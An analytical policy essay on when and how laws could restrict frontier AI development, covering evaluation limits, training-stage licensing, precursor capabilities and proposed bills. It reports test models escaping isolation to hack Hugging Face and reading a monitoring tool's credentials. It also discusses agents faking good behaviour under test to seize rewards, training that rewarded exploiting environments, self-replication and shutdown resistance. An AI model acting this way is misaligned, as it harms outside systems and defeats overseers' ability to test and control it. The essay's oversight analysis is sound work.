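Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest monitoring AI companies as well as their models. Existing tests mostly cover programming and barely measure how well a model chooses which ideas to pursue, and a good score doesn't guarantee that a model is useful in a real laboratory. Chan and colleagues would track how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing rather than people, and how often a company lets AI make high-stakes decisions.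 They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of these figures.

Those records would stay informative for longer than a test with a maximum score, and officials could collect them without running a dangerous model. But they would mostly describe models that staff are already using, so a government could use them to anticipate danger from the next training run, but only rarely from the one in progress.

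### Can anyone test a very capable planner?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that even improved tests might not help with AI agents that learn by reinforcement to pursue rewards over a long period and that plan better than people do.

Such an agent might get more reward by taking control of the process that hands out the reward and stopping humans from interfering. Testing whether it would do this is risky if the test gives it a real chance, because the agent may take it and the tester may not be able to undo the result. A test without that chance is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent may realise that the chance isn't real and behave well until a better opportunity comes, so a pass doesn't show what it would do then. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should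 forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

Passing a test lowers the chance that an agent is dangerous only if dangerous agents sometimes fail it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous, and that harmless agents always pass. If dangerous agents pass half the time, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 5%. If they pass one time in ten, it falls to about 1%. If they always pass, it stays at 10%, however many tests the developer runs.

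The argument is weaker where a tester can build a convincing simulation. An agent that mistakes a simulated bank for a real one might reveal its intentions without being able to steal any money. Cohen and colleagues can reply that a better planner will be harder to fool, which is probably true in the long run. But the conclusion then depends on whether testers or agents improve faster, and it is still unclear how capable an agent must be to count as "sufficiently capable". There may be a long period in which tests still catch most dangerous agents.

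Tests can provide good evidence of danger even when they can't provide good evidence of safety. In the example above, harmless agents always pass, so one failure would prove that the agent was dangerous. A ban that applies when a model fails a test could therefore catch some dangerous models. But it would be a mistake to rely on a rule that lets a developer continue as long as its model passes.

The argument also concerns what an agent would choose to do, rather than what it can do. A tester can find out whether a model is good at breaking codes without giving it access to a real bank. The same difficulty arises only if the model deliberately hides its skill. Tools for reading a model's internal workings might eventually reveal both hidden skills and likely choices, since they wouldn't depend on the model's behaviour, but nobody can yet use them to establish what a frontier model would do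 with real power.

The attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, supports the worry that tests may be unsafe. Anthropic later found that in one of its own evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

Neither case required the kind of agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, and better isolation might have prevented both. Anthropic's test was unsafe, and it was also uninformative until someone looked at the records. There were three incidents in 141,006 runs, so a developer that checked a thousand runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding even one.

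Cohen and colleagues' proposal does not rely on the results of such tests, but officials would still need a way to decide which agents are too capable to build. Cohen and colleagues suggested estimating an agent's capabilities from the resources that go into it, such as training compute, but this method has the same weakness as scaling laws.

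## Whether the law should apply at training, internal use or release

A ban could apply before training, during training, before internal use, or before release. At each later stage, officials can learn more about a model but can prevent less. Existing laws impose the most requirements on developers at release, which is also when outsiders can most easily see what a company is doing.

### Before release

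Waiting until release to apply the law has advantages. Testers can study the actual model and its safeguards instead of guessing what it can do from the size of a training run. Officials can examine a finished product without monitoring the company's daily work. Once the model is on sale, users, researchers, journalists and rivals will examine it too. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators get this information regardless of what the company chooses to disclose.

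A rule at release should also stop fewer harmless projects. Suppose 50 companies each plan a large training run in a year, and one of the runs would produce a dangerous model. Before training, an official who knows little more than how many chips each company will use might have to refuse 20 runs to be fairly sure of stopping the dangerous one. If the official could test the 50 finished models instead, refusing only three might be enough.

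Each mistake costs more at release, though, because the developer has already paid for the training. If a harmless model would earn $800 million and costs $500 million to train, a mistaken refusal costs the developer $300 million before training and $800 million at release. The 19 mistaken refusals before training would then cost $5.7 billion, and the two at release $1.6 billion. On these figures, waiting until release is cheaper unless it leads to more than three-eighths as many mistakes as deciding before training. A refusal at release is also easier to reverse, since the developer still has the model and can sell it as soon as an appeal succeeds.

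But this calculation leaves out any harm that the dangerous model does before its developer asks to release it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was harm of that kind. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of the two models involved was an internal research prototype that was "never intended for public release". Its later technical report attributed the attack mainly to this prototype, which a ban on release would never have covered.

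Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the models were trying to cheat on a hacking test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, doing much of this within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including the credentials for a monitoring tool that had raised an alert about such activity.

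An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet from their supposedly isolated environment. The monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). So there were weeks in which somebody could have prevented the attack, but a regulator waiting for an application to release the prototype would have had no reason to investigate.

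A model kept inside a company can also be stolen or help build its successor. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). In the earlier worked example, where progress ran at twice the 2025 pace, six months would use up a third of the window.

Some companies may never release their best models. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. One suggestion is to give outsiders the benefits through products for science, mathematics and business. That might be safer for the public than selling access to the models, but it would also be an easy way to avoid a release ban. New York and Illinois define deploying a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A company that designed a drug with a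 secret model and sold only the drug would not seem to be deploying the model, and could go on using it for AI research.

### Before internal use

A ban on internal use would close that gap and cover models that can be more dangerous than the versions customers see. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Some of these systems can also change the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

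Officials can observe very little. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know what a system can do to tell whether the law covers it, but can't demand that information until it knows the system is covered. Employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations, and reporting one could end their careers.

A ban on internal use could stop a finished model from doing AI research, but it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring what the models could do, and a company could reasonably call this testing, which comes before use. To cover such cases, the law would have to treat a model as in use whenever it could affect real computers outside a secure test environment. Even then, a company that wrongly believed its test environment was secure might think the law didn't apply.

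Developers could also stay below the threshold by improving a model gradually. Suppose a company must have its model reassessed whenever an update improves it by 10% or more. Twenty updates of 5% each would make it more than two and a half times as good without requiring a reassessment. Measuring improvement since the last assessment instead of since the last update would fix this, but somebody would still have to decide how to measure improvement.

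Kwon and Casper suggest two other ways to decide when the law applies. The first is to apply it when the company relies on a system for important work, or when the system can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria match the danger well, but officials would depend on the company to report them truthfully. The second is to limit the total compute that a company spends on running a model before it meets the safety requirements. This would be easier to check, but compute is a poor guide to danger. A model summarising millions of emails might use more compute than a model redesigning its successor.

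Stopping a model by mistake during internal use does less harm than doing so at release. Staff go back to the previous model, no customer loses a service, and the company can switch the new model on again within a day. The company could still fall behind if a rival abroad kept using an equally good model for research. Inspection would also be more intrusive, because officials would see how a company does its most valuable work. Kwon and Casper think confidentiality rules could deal with this, as they have in other high-risk industries. American nuclear inspectors, for example, work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

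### During training

A law could require developers to pause at set points in a training run and continue only if the model passed certain tests. An inspector could examine the test results, the record of compute used and the checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Failing a test would end the run before the model gained its full abilities, although a copy of the unfinished model would already exist.

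A short pause is fairly cheap because the developer can resume from the last checkpoint. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a week's delay costs about $34 million, or less if the chips can do other work. That is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs. A pause of several months would hurt the developer much more, mainly because rivals would use the time to catch up.

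Models also learn some of their bad behavior during training. Constantin reported that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A rule that applied only to finished models would take effect after they had learned to do this. Inspectors who examined what a training run was rewarding might notice the problem while the developer could still correct it, even if the model hadn't yet failed any test.

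A developer could avoid a checkpoint by ending the training run just before it and improving the model in other ways. New York and Illinois partly address this in their definitions of a frontier model, which set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute and count any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards it. It is less clear whether the compute that another model uses to write training data also counts. If it doesn't, a company could stay under the threshold by moving some of the work to a different model.

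### Before training

A rule that applies before training can prevent the most, because a model that nobody has trained can't be stolen or break into anything. But at that stage officials can examine only the data centre, the chips and the developer's plans.

Officials could still judge whether the developer was ready to train the model. A licence might depend on how well the company protected its weights, how securely it isolated models under test, and who had the authority to stop an experiment after an alert. An inspector can check all of this before training begins. At OpenAI, such an inspection might have revealed that a test could keep running after a serious alert. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining a recent model so that it could add more security, so such a condition seems workable.

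Medicine offers a precedent, because drug companies have to give American regulators detailed trial protocols before they test a drug on people (as Kwon and Casper note). Regulators can't know at that point whether the drug works, but they can judge whether the trial is reasonably safe to run. The comparison is weaker for a model that might defeat every precaution its developer could take. Good preparation wouldn't make it safe to build a superintelligence that nobody could contain, so a licence based on preparation would also need a limit on what anyone may build.

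Mistaken refusals are hardest to discover at the training stage. If officials wrongly refuse to let a company train a model, the model never exists, and nobody can prove that it would have been harmless. A cautious licensing office could go on making the same mistake for years. Developers would meanwhile keep their training runs just below the size that required a licence, and better algorithms would let them train more capable models at that size.

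### Which stages existing laws reach

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with the same core structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These laws mainly require developers to write safety frameworks and disclose information. The European Union's AI Act is broader, and an accompanying code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply.

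| Law | Before training | During training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | No licence | Risk assessment, if the Act covers the model | Coverage disputed | Detailed report on the model |
| California's SB 53 | No registration | No required checkpoints | Quarterly risk summaries | Public report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration | No required checkpoints | Quarterly risk summaries | Public report |
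| Illinois law | Registration from 2027 | No required checkpoints | Quarterly risk summaries | Public report |

Registration is the earliest duty in any of these laws. From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. Although this resembles a licence, officials do not judge whether the company should build the model. They learn only who is building frontier models, from a statement that covers matters such as the company's name, offices and owners.

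New York and Illinois define a large developer as one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Smaller developers don't have to register or report on internal use. A well-funded start-up that planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence could have no revenue, so keeping its models to itself would exempt it from the rules on internal use.

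The state laws all require large developers to send officials a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines the word. The summaries don't have to include the underlying test data. If progress ran at ten times the 2025 pace, officials would receive only one or two summaries during the 3.6-month window in the worked example. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, which would give officials better information but less often than the summaries.

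Developers must also report a "critical safety incident", and the text of the RAISE Act printed by the New York State Senate (2026) gives them 72 hours. It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face would count. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage). The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, though not hacking of OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue either way. Illinois uses the same definition.

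The EU's AI Act applies when a company places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Pistillo argues that this covers most internal use in the EU, but calls the question open. The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't extend to the development of commercial models. Research and testing before any use arguably fall outside the Act too.

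Once the Act covers a model, the code of practice goes further than any of the state laws. Developers who sign it must assess serious risks along "the entire model lifecycle" and continue development only if they find those risks acceptable. This is close to a checkpoint during training, although the developers help to define what is acceptable. But the code may not protect anyone from a model that its developer never sells or puts into service. Constantin reported that Europe's incident-reporting rules might not cover the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

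### What the companies' own frameworks require

The state laws let developers set their own danger thresholds and safeguards, so the companies' safety frameworks matter a great deal. Pistillo notes that by 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for automated AI research. The companies differed on when the safeguards had to be in place.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability. It requires safeguards during development only at the next level, "Critical". Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for models that had reached its thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's July 2026 policy ties stronger security and logging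 to its automated-research threshold, whether or not the company releases the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training".

On paper, Anthropic's safeguards for automated research apply earliest. But the difference may be smaller in practice, because Anthropic hadn't finished all of the planned measures when METR found that it had plausibly crossed the threshold.

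Companies also have a reason to switch safeguards off during tests, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. A law could require companies to keep such guardrails running during tests, set to alert staff without blocking the model so that they don't interfere with the measurement. Someone would have to be ready to act on the alerts, which OpenAI's staff were not on 27 June.

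New York and Illinois also require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. A company whose framework promised to stop training at a certain capability would be legally required to stop there. But the company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could remove the promise, continue training, and explain the change afterwards.

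## Which earlier capabilities and activities would have to be restricted

If a ban is to apply before anyone trains or uses a superintelligence, legislators have to restrict something that comes earlier. Campaigners and politicians have proposed several such precursors, from large training runs to AI that can resist shutdown. A good precursor would pass five tests:

- Superintelligence is hard to reach without it. If developers can easily go round it, restricting it achieves little.
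- It comes early enough, so that the window it opens is longer than the response lag.
- People can measure it, preferably before it does any harm.
- It is separable from useful AI, so a restriction would leave alone most of the tools that doctors, programmers and other people rely on.
- Governments can enforce the restriction, which means finding violations and stopping them.

Some of these tests conflict. A precursor that developers would need to build superintelligence is often hard to separate from useful AI. For example, a superintelligence would need skill at solving unfamiliar problems, but that skill also makes AI useful. Restricting something earlier also tends to affect more harmless projects.

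### Automated AI research

Many people put automated AI research first among the capabilities to restrict because it could shorten the time available to deal with every other danger. If models take over AI research, that time could shrink from years to months, whereas a model getting better at forging documents would leave it about the same.

Restricting automated research would delay superintelligence but might not prevent it, since human researchers could presumably develop it eventually. The delay could still give a government enough time to act when it would otherwise have been too slow.

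"Automated" is hard to define. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company would be violating any law that counted AI-written code as automation. If the law applied only when no human took part, a company could avoid it by keeping a few researchers on the project. Suppose AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed. Research would go ten times as fast, or a hundred times as fast if AI did 99%, and a ban on full automation wouldn't apply in either case.

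A law could instead limit the speed-up itself, as Anthropic's early-warning threshold does. But METR's estimates are too rough for a court to tell whether a company had exceeded the limit, so legislators would do better to restrict something they can count.

A rule could require human approval for certain steps in AI development. This works badly for small steps when there are many of them. An engineer who reviews 50 changes in an eight-hour day has almost ten minutes for each, but one who reviews 2,000 has about 14 seconds and will approve nearly everything. Approval works better for rare and important decisions, such as starting a large training run or giving a new model control of the company's research computers. Even then, the person approving a training run may depend on an AI to explain its purpose.

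A cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research would be harder to meet just by having someone sign off on the work. How much it slowed progress would depend on which compute it counted. In the formula Cotra uses, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. If a cap halved the compute for experiments and left labour unchanged, progress would fall to about 71% of its previous rate. If AI did nearly all the labour and the cap also halved the compute for running the AI systems doing it, progress would fall to 50%.

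The cap would also weaken as the company grew. If a company halved the share of its compute going to research but doubled its total compute every year, its research compute would return to the original amount after one year. And some work is hard to classify. An experiment on why a model misbehaves might count as safety research, even if the company uses the results to build a more capable model.

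Finally, a law could make companies wait before a new model does any AI research. Suppose a new model takes four months to develop at the current pace, and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast as the model before it did. Without a waiting period, a company would develop six new models in about 11 months, and the sixth would take just over two weeks. With a three-month wait after each model is ready, all six would take about 15 months, and the sixth about five weeks. The wait would give inspectors three months to examine each model before it helped to build another. Research would still speed up, because the company could use its older models in the meantime.

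All these limits leave most uses of AI alone, since a hospital doesn't need its software to design a better model. The skills needed for AI research are harder to separate from other uses, because a model that can write programs, run experiments and analyse the results for a drug company can do much the same for an AI company. Limiting what companies do with a model therefore disrupts other uses much less than banning models with those skills, but officials would need regular access to company records to enforce the limits.

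### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest precursor to measure, because a developer can calculate it before a run begins. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would also have to register any chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip launched in 2022, and the treaty converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" according to their computing power.

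The cluster limit would help enforce the training limits by slowing down forbidden runs. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, 16 of them need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Someone who stayed below the cluster limit could therefore complete a small run without inspectors noticing, but a forbidden run would take years. A hundred such clusters working together could complete a forbidden run in about 18 days, so inspectors would also have to look for groups of small clusters.

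The treaty's upper limit is very low by current standards. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier scaling-law example took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the treaty would have monitored but allowed it. New York and Illinois set their threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit. The treaty would stop companies from repeating the training runs that produced many of the models people already use.

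Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a much higher cap of 10^27 FLOP on training. He would also cap the compute for running a system at 10^20 FLOP per second, which is roughly the theoretical maximum of 100,000 H100 chips. A system running at that rate would take about four months to perform 10^27 operations.

A training cap doesn't stop a company from getting much more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer or by running thousands of copies together. A running cap would limit this, but it would have to apply to all the copies working on a project combined. Otherwise, the company could divide the work among ten systems that were each just below the cap.

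The two training caps differ a thousandfold mainly because their proponents disagree about which mistake is worse. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone can automate AI research, even if that means giving up many useful models. A cap of 10^27 would allow far more useful models, but might also allow one that could automate AI research. Nobody can calculate the right cap, because compute predicts a model's loss much better than its abilities.

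Large training runs are fairly easy to detect as long as they need huge data centres. Superintelligence may not always require data centres that large, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

### Research on algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about four years. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable or reduces the compute needed to train it. The restrictions would extend to research that makes the treaty harder to enforce, such as ways to train one model across many scattered computers.

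If superintelligence depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet, restricting research could be the most effective restriction. It might also be the hardest to enforce, because an important experiment can use little compute and an inspector may not recognize its importance. When researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, they trained the larger version in three and a half days on eight chips. The run took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the level at which the treaty would begin monitoring.

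Restricting research on algorithms would seriously harm free inquiry. A new algorithm may be a page of mathematics, and its author may have been working on statistics or data compression without thinking about AI. Researchers who couldn't tell which results were legal might avoid whole subjects. Restrictions on publishing could also fail in court. In 1996, an American judge ruled that source code was protected speech, in a case the mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought against export rules on encryption software.

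The restrictions would also hinder safety research. Learning how a model represents facts, for example, may also reveal a more efficient way to teach it facts. Forbidding such work would slow both dangerous progress and the research that might eventually make AI safe enough to build.

A narrower rule could cover only employees of companies with very large clusters. That would exempt universities and affect a few thousand people, whom inspectors could interview. The public would also lose less knowledge, because these companies already keep many of their best methods secret. But the companies would soon learn of discoveries made elsewhere. Limiting automated research is a more attractive place to begin, because it would slow the search for better algorithms without forbidding any human to think about them.

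### Self-replication, resisting shutdown and hacking

Some proposals focus on abilities that would help an AI escape control. In March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed in Beijing on red lines for AI. Under these, no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". It also should not be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it could cross the other lines.

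*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and several colleagues published later that year, has similar aims. To prevent superintelligence for 20 years, it would forbid AI that can break out of its computing environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. Developers would also have to justify in advance their belief that a system lacks forbidden abilities.

Developers don't need most of these abilities to build a superintelligence. A model could excel at AI research without ever having copied itself to another computer. The abilities are better seen as signs that a mistake would be hard to correct. A superintelligence that couldn't spread or resist shutdown would be much less dangerous than one that could, so restricting these abilities has some value even if it doesn't delay superintelligence.

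The scope of a restriction on self-replication would depend on its exact wording. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models could make working copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%, when given suitable software and told to do it. A ban on models that can copy themselves would cover both, but the result doesn't show that either model would copy itself against anyone's wishes or keep running for long on a stranger's server. A useful test would have to include getting access to new computers, paying for them and avoiding discovery.

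Few customers want a program that spreads without permission, so a ban on the behaviour would do little commercial harm. But the behaviour relies on ordinary skills that engineers want AI to have, such as copying files, renting servers and installing software.

Resistance to shutdown is even easier to separate from useful AI, because hardly anyone benefits from a model that won't stop. But resistance is hard to measure, because it depends on the situation and perhaps on whether the model identifies the situation as real. A developer can prove that a model has resisted once, but can't rule out future resistance even after a thousand shutdowns without it.

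Testers can measure hacking ability reasonably well by asking a model to break into computers they control, but security teams need the same skill to find flaws before criminals do. The attack on Hugging Face showed that models already have this ability. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents that involved lost control of models or access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A new law couldn't use the ability's first appearance as a warning, but it could require developers to contain models that have it.

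### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre also suggests restricting a combination of autonomy (the ability to pursue a goal with little supervision), generality (breadth of ability), and intelligence (how well a system performs difficult tasks). Aguirre thinks the most dangerous systems are those with a lot of all three.

Many useful AI systems lack generality, autonomy or both. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at a narrow task and pursues no goals. A driverless car acts by itself but can't write a contract. The chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost anything but did very little without another instruction. A ban on systems that are both general and autonomous would not affect any of these, and it would be hard to build a superintelligence without first building such a system.

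People can add autonomy after training. An engineer with the right software can turn a model that is already general and intelligent into an agent, and nobody can prevent this once the weights are public. The law would therefore have to restrict models that could become autonomous, including most leading chatbots.

There is also no agreed scale for any of the three properties. Current AI agents already have a fair amount of each, so legislators would need to decide how much to allow. A limit set above current systems might take effect too late, and one set below them would ban products that millions of people use.

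### How the candidates compare

| Precursor | Hard to do without | Early enough | Measurable | Separable from useful AI | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | For a fast route, yes | If the limit comes well before full automation | Poorly as a speed-up, better as compute | Well as an activity, poorly as a skill | With access to company records |
| Training compute | At present | If the cap is low | Very well | Poorly if the cap is low | Well for large data centres |
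| Algorithm research | Probably | Yes | Poorly | Poorly | Very poorly outside large companies |
| Self-replication | No | Simple forms already exist | Fairly well | Well as a behaviour | Poorly for open-weight models |
| Resisting shutdown | No | Uncertain | Poorly | Very well | Poorly if models hide it |
| Hacking | No | It has already appeared | Fairly well | Poorly | Poorly for open-weight models |
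| Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Yes | Depends on the levels chosen | Poorly | Well in principle | Poorly, since users can add autonomy |

Training compute and automated research are the best two things to restrict together. Officials could check a planned training run against a compute cap before it starts, and limits on automated research would slow the discoveries that would make the cap obsolete. A developer trying to evade both would have to rely on human researchers, and so progress more slowly, or hide a large data centre.

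### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, S. 5493, would ban both superintelligence and its precursors. In their summary, they define superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

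The first definition sounds more like human-level AI. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, Sanders's office instead described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence". The difference matters because AI could match humans years before it surpasses them. A prosecutor might argue that some models already match humans across "a broad range" of tasks.

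The reference to easy modification is a sensible addition. Without it, a company could keep a model just below the threshold and push it over at any time with better prompts or a little more training.

The bill's rule on precursors goes further still. According to Del Schlangen's November 2026 examination of the text for Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill lists six "precursor characteristics", its term for anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The ban on deployment covers internal use, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping a model off the market.

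The list begins with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and it includes hacking. Sanders's office also gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of the dangerous abilities the bill would outlaw.

Those three correspond closely to precursors in other proposals, but they pass different tests. A single prohibition on all three treats a model that refuses to switch off the same as one that is good at finding security flaws. The phrase "could lead to" doesn't distinguish them either, since it would fit almost any improvement in reasoning.

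The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that violated the bans would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

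### Would the bill outlaw existing systems?

Schlangen argues that it would, citing the sponsors' own press release, in which they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both are listed characteristics, so if the sponsors are right about the models, anyone who possesses one would be breaking the law.

The case is weaker for research than for hacking. People could reasonably disagree about whether doubling the pace of research, as METR estimated at Anthropic, is a "great" acceleration. Schlangen replies that "automate" carries no such condition, so a model that automates research would qualify however small the gain. But the bill refers to automating the process of research, and METR found that the most important parts still needed people. A company could therefore argue that its model automates many tasks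 within the process but not the process itself. A court might agree, but this defence would be risky for an executive facing 20 years in prison.

Such an argument would be much harder to make about hacking. Displaying one characteristic is enough to make a system illegal, so OpenAI could not keep the prototype that attacked Hugging Face even if everyone agreed it was useless at research.

Schlangen's objection is therefore right about at least some leading models, and probably about many more. It doesn't show that every chatbot would be illegal, because a small model that summarises emails and writes simple programs may have none of the six characteristics.

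The bill's sponsors may not mind its breadth. They want advanced AI development to stop for a while, and they already consider some existing systems dangerous, so it would be strange for them to exempt every existing system. They also plan for an agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect some existing models to need changes. But removing a capability takes time, and a company has to possess the model while it does so. Unless the law includes a transition period, the company would be committing an offence during that time.

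It may also be impossible to remove some dangerous abilities without weakening useful ones. To find a security flaw, a model has to understand how a program works and what might make it fail, and a good programmer needs the same knowledge. A developer could train the model to refuse hacking requests, but the underlying ability would remain, and someone might easily undo that training.

Banning possession creates another difficulty because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That standard makes sense for a company that ignores an obvious danger in its own laboratory, but it is harsher for a student who downloads an open-weight model suspecting it might be good at hacking. A ban on funding could similarly cover investors who have never seen the test results.

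Legislators could fix much of this without giving up on early restrictions. They could set measurable levels for each characteristic, allow possession under secure conditions while developers make changes, and reserve prison for people who knowingly train or run a forbidden system. They could also regulate the activity rather than the capacity. A car may be able to reach 200 kilometres an hour, but the driver breaks the law only by driving too fast. This approach works well for AI research inside a company that inspectors can visit, but less well for a model that might escape, because nobody may be able to stop it by the time it does something illegal.

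### Narrower limits on self-improvement

In November 2026, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a really important priority for the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to S. 5493. That bill does little to answer the question because, as Reason notes, it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

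A narrow bill could drop hacking from the list and leave security companies free to use AI, but it would still face the broad bill's hardest problem. If it borrowed the words "automate or greatly accelerate" and applied them to a model's capacity, it could still outlaw leading models. Applying them to what developers do would let people keep using those models for other work. Representative Ro Khanna also planned a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

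California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, is a more detailed attempt to limit the activity. Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between research and development, reducing risks, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the reports.

The bill would cap the share of compute that a company may devote to recursive self-improvement and make companies wait before they use new models to train others. Focal News reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving AI companies but didn't name them.

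The office could also require a company to spend a minimum share of its compute on reducing risks, and could delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. These steps protect companies from careless orders but add to the response lag. Because the duty to report would already be in force, officials would at least have recent figures to start from.

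*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses the bill but warns that there will be some very good objections to its key provisions. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, fearing that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively, but supports this one because recursive self-improvement could now be less than a year away. The pseudonymous commentator Roon supports some of the provisions but worries about capping a fraction of compute.

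A cap on the fraction of its chips that a company may use for self-improvement would favor larger companies. If the cap were 20%, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 of them for self-improvement, while a company with 100,000 chips could use only 20,000, even if the smaller company was more careful. A company could also raise its limit by buying more chips for customer service.

Quarterly reviews could correct for growth in a company's compute. If its total compute doubled every year, officials would have to cut the share permitted for self-improvement by about 16% each quarter to keep the amount constant. They would have to cut it faster if better algorithms also let the company do more research with each chip, so they would need to estimate algorithmic progress. Anthropic redacted that kind of information from METR's public report.

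A state can act only against companies within its jurisdiction, and even those might move some of their research elsewhere. But many of the leading companies are in California, and a limit that applied to all of them could make each less afraid of falling behind. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in favour of the bill, said companies neglect basic safety practices because they aren't willing to risk falling behind.

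The same package also includes AB 1 and SB 11. AB 1 would strengthen California's existing transparency law, lower its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, put independent evaluators inside companies and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

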